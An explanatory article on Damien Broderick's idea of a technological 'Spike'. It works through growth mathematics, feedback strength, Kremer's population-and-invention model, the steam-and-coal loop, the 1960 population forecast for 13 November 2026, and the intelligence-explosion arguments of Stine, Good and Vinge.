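# The technological spike: the idea that technologies speed each other up

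## What the spike is and which kinds of growth produce one

The Spike is a name for a near-vertical rise in the rate of technological change, in which several technologies, computing above all, speed one another up. The Australian writer and critic Damien Broderick coined the name and used it as the title of a 1997 book. The idea came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who called it the Singularity. Broderick said in an interview that Locus published as *Damien Broderick* (2005) that he found Vinge's word "kind of clunky". He preferred a shorter one that people could picture as a line on a graph that rises slowly for centuries and then turns almost straight up.

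Engineers use computers to design the next generation of chips, and biologists use computers to read genomes. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, expected such links between technologies to matter for much larger advances too. He thought human-level machine intelligence might well need nanotechnology (building devices at the scale of molecules) or a thorough command of biology from DNA upward.

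There are three claims inside the idea, and they need separate evidence:

- Technologies help each other. Progress in one raises the rate at which others improve, and the help runs in both directions (mutual acceleration).
- The help is strong enough for growth rates to keep rising, rather than holding steady or falling.
- The rise lasts long enough to transform society before something stops it.

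Broderick cared about transformation at least as much as about the curve. He wrote that the name suited both the shape on the graph and what the change would do to human life as a whole. Of the three claims, the claim that technologies help each other is the easiest to support, since examples are everywhere. It is also the weakest, and a long list of examples can make a spike look much better supported than it is.

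### Shapes of growth

A single technique usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then levelling off near a limit. Suppose a device starts at a performance of 1, has a ceiling of 100, and at first nearly doubles each year. It reaches about 4 after two years, 24 after five, 72 after eight and 91 after ten. The early years look like unlimited doubling, which would have given 1,024 by year ten. The standard equation for this path, the logistic equation, takes steady percentage growth and subtracts a braking term, which is negligible at the start but cancels almost all the growth near the ceiling.

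In exponential growth, the percentage rate neither falls nor rises, so the doubling time stays constant. Something that grows by 10 percent a year doubles about every 7.3 years, whether it starts at 1 or at a million. Exponential growth is steady in this sense, although people often use "exponential" to mean "explosive".

A field can keep growing after each of its techniques levels off. Broderick (2012) described the Spike as a series of accelerating S-curves, each of which replaces the one before as it levels off. Suppose each technique improves the field tenfold before it runs out. If each lasts ten years, the field improves tenfold per decade, which is exponential growth. If each lasts half as long as its predecessor (ten years, then five, then two and a half), the field has improved a thousandfold after 17.5 years, and the pace is still rising. A spike depends on how quickly successors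 arrive and whether they keep arriving, so the exhaustion of one technique is poor evidence against it.

Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises over time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a paper about AI systems that help to build better AI systems, gives the example of growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. After ten months of this pattern, the total is 67 times the starting level, compared with 2.6 times for steady growth of 10 percent a month. Double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, is faster still. An example is the series 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, where each number is the square of the one before.

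Both of these series stay finite at every date, but in a finite-time singularity the solution of the equation becomes infinite at a particular moment. Ord takes an example from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. If computers did all the work of making computers faster, each doubling of speed would halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, the next six months, and so on. The waiting times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit before that date.

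Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if its doubling times shrink fast enough. If successive doublings take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds two years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, growth is still superexponential, but the total has no upper limit. Ten doublings take 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2, and a thousand take 7.5. This slower pattern is roughly double exponential growth, which never reaches infinity.

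A spike needs superexponential growth, but not a singularity. Broderick quotes the systems expert Dan Clemmensen, who expected progress to become "hyper-exponential". Clemmensen said this would not be a true mathematical singularity, but would be too fast for the difference to matter.

### Two technologies that help each other

Suppose two technologies have performance levels x and y, both starting at 1, and each improves only because of the other. We can consider three rules for how much they help each other.

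Under proportional help, each technology gains 0.1 times the other's level per year. The two start equal and obey the same rule, so they stay equal. Each therefore gains 0.1 times its own level per year, which is steady growth that follows e^(0.1t).

Under compounding help, each technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to the other's level. Here x grows at a rate of 0.1y and y at a rate of 0.1x, so x gains 0.1xy per year, which equals 0.1x² because x and y are equal. Both follow 1/(1 − 0.1t) and become infinite at t = 10.

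Under weak help, each technology gains 0.1 times the square root of the other's level each year, so a technology that has become four times as good is only twice as useful to the other. Both levels follow (1 + 0.05t)², and their growth rate falls from 10 percent a year at the start to 5 percent after twenty years.

| Years | Proportional help | Compounding help | Weak help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
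| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.56 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.24 |
| 20 | 7.39 | no value after year 10 | 4 |

In all three columns, each technology speeds up the other. If y stayed at 1 under compounding help, x would grow at a steady 10 percent a year and reach 2.46 in year nine instead of 10. If y stayed at 1 under either of the other rules, x would gain only a constant 0.1 a year. Yet only compounding help produces a spike, so proving that two technologies accelerate each other doesn't establish which of the three columns describes them.

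In the first rows, all three versions start at 10 percent growth, and after a year they differ by less than 1 percent. Real data are noisy, so nobody could tell the versions apart that early.

### Feedback strength

The three cases differ in feedback strength. This is the percentage by which the output of new knowledge rises when all existing knowledge rises by 1 percent and research effort (the people, money and computing that go into the work) stays constant. In the example, "all existing knowledge" means x and y together. Under proportional help, raising both by 1 percent raises the yearly gains by 1 percent, so the feedback strength is 1. Under compounding help, the gains depend on x times y, which rises by about 2 percent, so the strength is 2. Under weak help, the gains rise by about half a percent, so the strength is 0.5.

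The threshold is 1, and the reason is short. Economists commonly write the growth of technology as

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the level of technology, k is a constant and r is the feedback strength. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). If r is 1, the A drops out and the rate is constant. If r is above 1, the rate rises as A rises. If r is below 1, every advance makes the next percentage point harder to get.

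If the feedback strength is only slightly above 1, the singularity comes much later. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), writes the exponent as (n+1)/n and shows that the solution becomes infinite at t = n. Growth in this equation starts at 100 percent per unit of time. If it starts at 10 percent a year instead, the singularity comes after 10 years with a feedback strength of 2, after 100 years with a strength of 1.1, and after 1,000 years with a strength of 1.01.

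*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) finds that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. In the equations they eventually do, but with a strength of 1.1, the growth rate takes fifty years to climb from 10 to 20 percent. In that time, a war, a change in research budgets or the exhaustion of an important technique could easily outweigh the effect. A strength slightly above 1 would therefore satisfy the claim that growth rates keep rising, but it would not settle whether society would be transformed.

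The measurement has to cover the whole system, because feedback that looks too weak in one part may be strong enough when combined with feedback in other parts. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) consider a fixed population in which knowledge and capital (machines, buildings and equipment) both grow. New knowledge depends on existing knowledge raised to one power and on capital raised to another, while capital accumulates from the economy's output. Knowledge alone would need a power above 1 to reach a singularity. When capital grows too, the two powers need only add up to more than 1, so 0.6 for each would be enough. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition for many linked fields of research.

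Feedback strength is harder to infer from history than the formula suggests, partly because the formula assumes constant research effort, which has been rare. Suppose the true strength is 0.5, but the number of researchers grows by 2 percent a year and output rises in proportion. Technology then settles into steady growth of 4 percent a year. Someone who saw only a chart of the technology would see a clean exponential and might infer a strength of 1, even though growth would fade if the number of researchers stopped rising.

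The feedback strength can also change as technology advances. Ord examines the equation dA/dt = A log A, which leads to double exponential growth. Its feedback strength is always above 1 but falls toward 1 as A grows, from about 1.14 when A is a thousand to about 1.07 when A is a million. Growth rates rise forever without producing a singularity. A measured strength above 1 is therefore good evidence that growth rates were rising during the period measured, but Ord warns that no local measurement can establish what happens later unless one already knows the form of the equation.

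### What an infinite value means

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the history of world population with a curve that had a finite-time singularity, meaning that it reached infinity at a finite date. Johansen and Sornette recount that the curve fitted the past well and became infinite in 2026. The 1960 paper's title gave the exact day, Friday 13 November. The population growth rate then peaked at about 2.1 percent a year around 1970 and fell. By the time of the blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011), falling fertility had clearly broken the trend.

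The predicted date of the singularity shifts by decades with the choice of formula, which makes it a poor forecast even setting aside that a population can't become infinite. When Johansen and Sornette refitted population data running to 1998, a simple curve gave a singularity in 2078. Adding a term for oscillations around the trend gave 2056 as the best fit and 2079 as an alternative.

Physicists often meet such infinities and take them as a sign that the equation is missing a term. Johansen and Sornette give the example of a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the ideal equations, it wobbles faster and faster and completes infinitely many turns in a finite time. A real coin does speed up, but friction with the air and the table, which the equations leave out, then stops it. Johansen and Sornette read the population curve the same way, as a sign of an approaching change of regime, and count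 the slowdown since 1970 as the beginning of that change. This is reasonable as physics, but if both acceleration and deceleration count as support for the model, population figures alone cannot do much to test it.

For technology, the missing terms are the physical ceilings on each technique, as on the S-curve, and the time that improvement takes. Ord points out that feedback runs in cycles, in which someone designs a better tool, builds it, and only then uses it to design the next. If no cycle can be shorter than some minimum, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each cycle adds. For example, the equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity at t = 1 when A starts at 1. If A instead grows in yearly steps, each adding the square of the current level, it runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This series has no singularity, but it would still count as a spike.

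Ord considers a milder path plausible for AI, in which each cycle improves the technology by a fixed proportion while the cycles get shorter. With a gain of 20 percent per cycle, cutting the cycle from a year to a month raises growth from 20 percent a year to nearly ninefold a year. The growth rate rises only while the cycles are shortening. Growth then becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and later plateaus. On this path, the important quantities are the minimum cycle time and the height of the plateau, not the date of a singularity in some simpler equation.

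Occasionally a quantity really does become infinite, and the result is harmless. An example is the number of tasks a machine completes between failures. If the machine's error rate falls from one in a hundred to one in a thousand and then to zero, this number rises from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, which means only that the machine has become reliable at those tasks.

Social upheaval can happen without rising growth rates. Ord notes that if AI research became ten times faster and stayed at that multiple, each year would bring a decade of progress, even with no change in the shape of its curve.

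## Two historical feedback loops, steam with coal and population with invention

In two well-documented feedback loops, steam power and the production of coal and iron sped each other up, as did population and invention. The loop between steam, coal and iron made steam power much cheaper, but its growth rates did not keep rising. Growth rates in the loop between population and invention rose over thousands of years, until birth rates began to fall in the 1960s.

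### Steam, coal and iron

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine. Deep mines flood, so pumping let miners reach more coal. Ironmasters had begun to smelt iron with coke, which is made from coal, so cheaper coal made iron cheaper, and engine makers could cast large cylinders in iron instead of brass. James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769, but steam leaked past its piston until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine in the 1770s that bored cylinders accurately. Wilkinson then used one of Watt's engines to blow air into a blast furnace.

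Coal and steam engines therefore helped each other, and the engines came to need much less coal for the same work. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts collected the figures in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). Newcomen engines burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century 2.

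The efficiency of steam engines had a physical limit. A pound of good coal contains enough energy for about five horsepower-hours, so even a perfect engine would burn 0.2 pounds per horsepower-hour. Newcomen's engine turned less than 1 percent of the coal's energy into work, and the engines of the early 1900s about 10 percent. Efficiency could therefore rise at most another tenfold, and the physics of heat engines keeps the possible gain well below that.

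If the loop had been strong enough for a spike, the cost of steam power would have fallen faster and faster. The table gives estimates from Crafts (2004), the journal version of the paper. The first two columns of figures cover stationary engines, and the last also includes railways and steamships.

| Period | Fall in real cost of steam power (% a year) | Growth in steam horsepower per worker (% a year) | Steam's contribution to growth in British output per worker (percentage points a year) |
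|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.06 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 0.31 |

Costs fell quickly after Watt, hardly at all for the next thirty years, quickly again with high-pressure steam, and then more slowly. The thirty-year pause rests partly on an assumption, because the data for 1800–1830 are thin. Horsepower per worker grew at 4 to 5 percent a year throughout, which is close to exponential growth. Improvement in ships' engines slowed more clearly. They burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour around the time of the first continuous steam crossing of the Atlantic in 1838, 5 by the early 1850s, 2.5 by 1870 and 1.25 by 1914. The first two halvings took less than twenty years each, and the third took more than forty.

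Cheap coal also worked against the loop by giving engine users less reason to save fuel and so to improve the engine. In Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, engineers serving the tin mines pioneered high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century. The cotton mills of Lancashire had cheap coal and kept using low-pressure engines until better boilers arrived in the 1840s.

#### How much steam added to the economy

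Crafts used growth accounting, which divides economic growth among its sources. Steam could raise output per worker by giving each worker more steam power, or by making each unit of steam power cheaper.

From 1870 to 1910, the horsepower of stationary steam engines per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year. Income from these engines was 2.2 percent of national income, so the extra power contributed about 0.09 percentage points a year. Over the same forty years, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, this saved £37.7 million a year, or 1.84 percent of GDP, which adds another 0.05 points a year. Railways contributed 0.07 points and steamships 0.10, bringing the total to 0.31 points a year.

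Steam's contributions to growth were small. Crafts's accounts imply that British output per worker grew by a little under 0.4 percent a year during the classic industrial revolution (1780–1831), and that steam supplied perhaps a twentieth of that growth. In 1831–73 growth was about 1.15 percent a year, and steam at its peak supplied roughly a third. By comparison, computers and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in 1974–90.

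Steam's contribution also came late, peaking about a century after Watt's invention. Water power stayed competitive for decades, and steam matched it only in 1830. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any. Steamships became practical for long voyages only once their engines left room for cargo beside the coal and cheap steel in the 1880s made their hulls lighter.

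Growth accounting can miss indirect benefits, such as those from reorganising a factory around a new source of power. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, since the main advances in textile machinery were first developed for other kinds of power. They may have been larger after 1850, because smoother and more efficient engines made it easier to concentrate manufacturing in big plants. Including them would probably raise the estimates of steam's contribution most after 1850, so the contribution would be larger but would not start earlier.

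Steam's contribution fell after 1870 mainly because most of the railways had been built. Growth in railway capital per worker dropped from 22.8 percent a year in 1830–50 to 0.4 percent a year in 1870–1910. The loop slowed along ordinary S-curves, as gains in engine efficiency shrank and fewer places still needed a railway. These figures track steam's effect on the whole economy rather than the effect of engines on further engine design, so they don't measure feedback strength directly. But both the rise and the fall in the growth rates are hard to reconcile with feedback strong enough to keep growth accelerating.

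In a later paper, *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), Crafts argues that the essence of the industrial revolution was "the invention of a new method of invention" rather than fast short-run productivity growth. On that view, the most important feedback worked through inventors.

### More people, more inventions

An invention takes the same work to create whether ten people use it or a billion. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more inventions, and everyone can use them. For most of history, better technology also meant more food and therefore more people. The economist Michael Kremer combined these two effects in a few lines of equations in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

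Let A be the level of technology and p the population. Land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less output than the one before, and total output is A × p^a, where a is less than 1. Income per person is output divided by p, or A × p^(a−1). Kremer assumes that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so in the simplest version income stays at that level. Population is then proportional to A^(1/(1−a)). If a is two-thirds, a value Kremer uses, population is proportional to A³, so doubling A multiplies the population by eight.

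For inventions, Kremer assumes

dA/dt = gpA

where g is each person's inventiveness. Technology therefore grows at the percentage rate gp. Because population is proportional to A³, it grows three times as fast, at 3gp. Writing c for 3g gives

dp/dt = cp²

and the solution, starting from a population of p₀, is

p = 1/(1/p₀ − ct)

The growth rate of population is proportional to its size, as under compounding help, so population follows a hyperbola that goes to infinity at t = 1/(cp₀).

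Growth accelerates because population responds to technology. If population p stayed constant, technology would grow at the steady rate gp, with a feedback strength of 1. When population is free to respond, dA/dt becomes proportional to A⁴. Even if existing knowledge did not help inventors, so that dA/dt was gp, it would be proportional to A³, and growth would still accelerate to a singularity.

Kremer considered whether technology could have produced the same history without population growth. This would have required a feedback strength of about 4. But technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and a strength of 4 would have multiplied its growth rate by eight. The actual growth rate did not rise anywhere near that much. From modern growth rates, Kremer concluded that the feedback strength of technology alone is at most 1.

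#### The test on a million years of population

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. Annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts. The last column below applies that ratio to selected dates.

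| Year | Population (millions) | Growth in the following period (% a year) | Growth predicted from population (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

The fit is good over a huge range, but using only eight dates makes it look smoother than it was. The population was growing by 0.14 percent a year in 1000 BC, when it was 50 million, but by only 0.05 percent in AD 600, when it was 200 million. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death stopped or reversed growth between 1200 and 1400, and war and the fall of the Ming dynasty stopped it again after 1600. In some versions of the test, the relationship loses statistical significance for centuries at a time. Kremer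 argues that it holds over periods long enough for disasters to average out.

The early population figures are the weakest part of the evidence. Those before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology, not censuses. Kremer's main source, the 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, puts world population in 4000 BC at 7 million. Edward Deevey's series, which Kremer also tested, puts it at 86.5 million. In Deevey's series, growth then slows from 0.07 percent a year to 0.01 percent for the next four thousand years, so whether growth accelerated in that period depends on which estimate is right.

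Many later datasets share sources, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are correct. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for *What We Owe the Future*, a book on the long-term future, traces the connections. Angus Maddison's economic series relies heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all its population estimates before 1500. The economist J. Bradford De Long bases his world output figures on Kremer's population numbers. In a paper hosted by Equitable Growth, De Long warns that estimates can be similar without being correct.

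Kremer had anticipated part of this problem. Random errors would tend to hide the pattern, since a population estimate that is too low for one date makes the growth that follows look too high. A shared bias would be more serious. Kremer found no sign that McEvedy and Jones had his model in mind, because they describe population as rising after a major invention and then levelling off. This makes it less likely that they built the result into their estimates, but it can't make up for missing evidence. The extremely slow growth before farming and the acceleration of the past few centuries both seem secure, but the exact shape of growth in between seems uncertain.

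#### Regions cut off by the sea

The end of the last ice age provides a second test that needs less detailed population data. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas began to flood the land bridges between continents and islands. Contact almost stopped between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster.

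By 1500, the five regions ranked in technology in the same order as their initial populations. The Old World had the most advanced technology, and the Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked some of the tools used on the mainland, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

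That figure overstates the strength of the test. A larger landmass also has more species to domesticate and a greater variety of climates, so a comparison of five regions can't separate the effect of people from the effect of land. The model also predicts rank better than quantities. To match the Old World's population density in 1500, Kremer set c about six times as high as the estimate from world population. The model then gave the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre instead of 0.36. He suggests that errors in the starting population and differences in land quality may explain part of the gap, and accepts that the simple equations may also be wrong. The test is decent evidence that isolation and small populations slow invention, but poor evidence for a precise hyperbola.

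### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had based their 1960 forecast on almost the same curve, without an economic model behind it. They argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural limits, and its growth rate would rise with its size. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

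N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is world population and t is the date in years. The 0.87 is what gives 13 November. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was never a serious result, and Kremer took it for a joke. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is nearly Kremer's hyperbola. Each extra billion people adds about 0.56 percentage points to annual growth, compared with Kremer's 0.52.

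The table compares the equation with estimates of actual population. The estimates up to 1990 come from Kremer's data, and those for 2021 and 2025 come from the World Bank series in FRED's *Population, Total for World*.

| Date | 1960 equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2021 | 34 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 130 | 8.2 |
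| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

Any figure for the world's population on a particular day is an estimate. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026 and growth of 0.83 percent a year. At that rate, the population would reach about 8.33 billion on 13 November. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower 8.2 billion for July.

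Population growth had peaked long before, at 2.3 percent a year in 1963 according to Our World in Data. That peak is earlier and higher than the one around 1970 that Johansen and Sornette used. It came three years after the forecast appeared, but the equation seemed accurate for another thirty years. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast about halfway to the forecast date. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it fell behind around 1993.

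The delay occurred because population had first built up a lead over the equation. In 1963 population was growing 2.3 percent a year, while the equation implied only about 1.5 percent. By 1980 the equation implied 2.1 percent and rising, while actual growth over the next decade was 1.8 percent, but the lead took years to disappear. Anyone who watched only the level of population would have missed the change for three decades, although the growth rate showed it much earlier.

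### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Women had about 5.3 children on average in 1963, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2026, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*. The 1960 paper proposed a deliberate effort to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

Kremer's fuller model explains why the loop might break in this way. The simple version assumes that population adjusts instantly to better technology, but people can only have children so fast. As technology speeds up, population falls behind and income per person rises. At low incomes, this rise leads to more surviving children and faster population growth, but at high incomes, birth rates fall. Kremer cites several possible reasons, including better education and higher wages, which increase the income parents give up to spend time on children. Past a certain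 income, further progress therefore slows population growth.

The loop weakened because technology had become good enough to make people richer, and richer people chose smaller families. Famine and overcrowding did not end it. The model was built after the slowdown had begun, so it did not predict it, but it did imply that population growth would keep falling as incomes rose, which has happened since 1993. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent in the UN's estimate ten years earlier.

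More inventors may well still produce more inventions, but the number of inventors no longer grows automatically. Kremer combines the historical pattern with modern growth rates, assuming that technology grows by 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent in the leading economies. This gives a feedback strength of about 0.4 for knowledge alone, well below the threshold of 1. In the long run, technology would then grow at twice the rate of population, or about 1.7 percent a year at today's world population growth. Once population stopped growing, the long-run growth rate of technology would fall to zero.

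This estimate is rough because it assumes that the modern economy has already settled into its long-run path and that inventors are a fixed share of the population. Countries can keep research growing for a long time by educating more people and moving more of them into research, but the share of people who do research cannot rise forever. Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that AI could restart the loop by turning money into researchers.

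## From trend curves to Broderick's Spike, 1961 to 2001

The idea of a technological spike began with trend curves that ran off the top of the graph, and an explanation for them came later. In 1961, a year after von Foerster's population forecast, the American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine drew similar curves for technology. By 2001 Damien Broderick had a mechanism for them, in which seven lines of research help one another advance. He did not work out how strong that help would have to be to produce such curves.

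### Stine's curves

In "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", Stine accused science fiction writers of expecting too little. In the part that circulates as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, he predicted that crewed vehicles would approach infinite speed by 1982. He also predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, roughly twenty trillion times what humanity uses today.

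Staff at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew the speed curve in 1953 to persuade people that space flight was close. The curve joins the top speeds of successive vehicles. The table uses Stine's figures, with Mach 2 and orbital speed converted to miles per hour.

| Period | Fastest crewed vehicle at the end | Rise in top speed (mph) | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1905 | Train | 40 to 128 | 1.1 |
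| 1905–1938 | Aeroplane | 128 to 500 | 4.2 |
| 1938–1952 | Aeroplane | 500 to 1,300 | 7.1 |
| 1952–1961 | Spacecraft in orbit | 1,300 to 17,500 | 33 |

The growth rate rose in every period, so the curve was superexponential. Stine reported that it still bent upward on paper with a logarithmic scale for speed and a reversed logarithmic scale for time. A hyperbola like von Foerster's is a straight line on such paper, provided the time scale counts down to the right end date. According to Stine, Air Force officers used the curve in 1953 to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957, which is when Sputnik did.

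Stine saw that each kind of vehicle levelled off near its practical limit, and that the combined curve kept rising because a new kind took over. He had no idea what would replace the rocket, but because the curve kept rising, he concluded that a major breakthrough must be due within twenty years. He treated other trends the same way. He predicted that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that computers might have as many circuits as the human brain by 1970. He wrote that all the curves would turn vertical before 2000.

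Broderick (1997) used Stine's trend curves as a warning. In *STINE*, a passage from *The Spike* that he posted to a mailing list, he dismissed them as "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". He pointed out that athletes keep breaking records, but nobody will ever run a mile in a tenth of a second. The mistake is to treat the combined curve as if it had its own momentum. A locomotive's speed does very little to help anyone design a rocket, so past speeds give no reason to expect the next vehicle sooner. They also don't reveal physical limits such as the speed of light.

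Stine did have some notion that technologies speed each other up. He criticised writers who let one trend advance while everything else stood still. He also described how a new metal might make a gadget possible, which engineers could then "cross-fertilize" with another science to produce an instrument for a third field. But he got his dates by extending each curve separately.

In 1996, Broderick asked Stine about the predictions, and Stine replied that science fiction was still too conservative. Broderick thought that parts of the future might resemble Stine's projections, given another 50 or 100 years. That reading is generous, because a trend curve is mainly useful for predicting when something will happen, and a forecast that can slip by a century doesn't do that.

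### Machines that design machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good gave a better reason to expect acceleration, based on computing. He considered a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

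The argument shows that there would be a feedback loop, but not that it would be strong enough for an explosion. Suppose each generation of machines works twice as fast as the one before. If each new design takes one and a half times as much work as the last, each generation takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many generations fit into four times the length of the first. If each new design takes three times as much work, each generation takes 50 percent longer than the one before, and progress slows down. Good's definition of the machine doesn't settle which case applies.

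Vinge, from whom Broderick took the idea, widened the argument beyond AI. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His case for runaway progress was an analogy with evolution. Humans can try out ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would outpace humans in the same way, and part of their progress would be creating even more intelligent successors.

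The date depended mainly on computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while others thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power keeps doubling every 18 months, closing the smaller gap takes 15 years and closing the larger one takes 50, so a ten-million-fold disagreement about the brain moves the date by only 35 years.

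Vinge doubted that hardware progress would continue if the larger estimate was right. Chips would become too complex for engineers to design without much more capable software, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. In this account, progress in hardware and progress in software depend on each other, so a failure in one stops both. In replies to critics in 1998, Vinge called this possibility "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". (Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.) Under the counterpoint, the best achievable effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each thousandfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount. Vinge offered this as a scenario, not an established principle.

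Even the counterpoint wouldn't necessarily prevent a spike. If the effectiveness of software set the percentage growth rate of hardware, hardware would follow the double exponential equation that Ord examined. If it set only the absolute yearly gain, growth would slow. The outcome depends on how much improvements in software speed up the improvement of chips, and neither Moore's law nor its counterpoint gives that number. Vinge (2005) listed software too weak to support radical hardware research as one of the symptoms to watch for.

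In an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge ranked a failure to manage complexity as the second most likely outcome, behind a very sudden takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether faster thinking leads to faster progress. He noted that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that its rate had hardly changed as computers became far faster. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter. The reply is fair, but it also means that the record up to 1998 could not support the theory. Hanson added that if computing came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its existing rate, the economy might double every two years, which would be extremely fast by historical standards but still exponential growth.

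#### Whether anything becomes vertical

Vinge and Broderick disagreed about the shape of the curve. Vinge did not think that his Singularity required a vertical asymptote, a vertical line that a curve approaches as it heads toward infinity. His only central claims were that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence fairly soon and that progress afterwards would be harder to understand than any before it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had identified near-vertical progress as a separate part of the idea. Vinge agreed, and called such progress a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

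In his essay *Tearing Toward the Spike* (2001), Broderick went further and expected a vertical asymptote in the rate of change. This could mean a literal finite-time singularity, with the difficulties that brings, or just a rise so fast that its difference from a true asymptote doesn't matter. Either way, Broderick made a claim about growth rates that Vinge's argument did not need. If superhuman machines arrived and technology then advanced at a steady 20 percent a year, Vinge could be right even though Broderick was wrong.

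### Successive S-curves and seven paths

*The Spike* appeared in Australia in 1997, and a revised edition followed in the United States in 2001, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*. In the revised edition, Broderick supported his picture of successive S-curves by citing a 1995 talk in which Vinge applied the same picture to computing.

Stine had drawn the same kind of curve for vehicles. If a curve joining horses to trains and trains to rockets means little, then one joining each kind of computer chip to the next needs further justification. There are two good candidates. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so each generation can help bring about the next one sooner. Chip makers also earn enough from each generation to pay for research into many possible successors at once, as Broderick himself points out. Both reasons make a successor more likely, but they don't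 show that successors will arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, as a spike requires.

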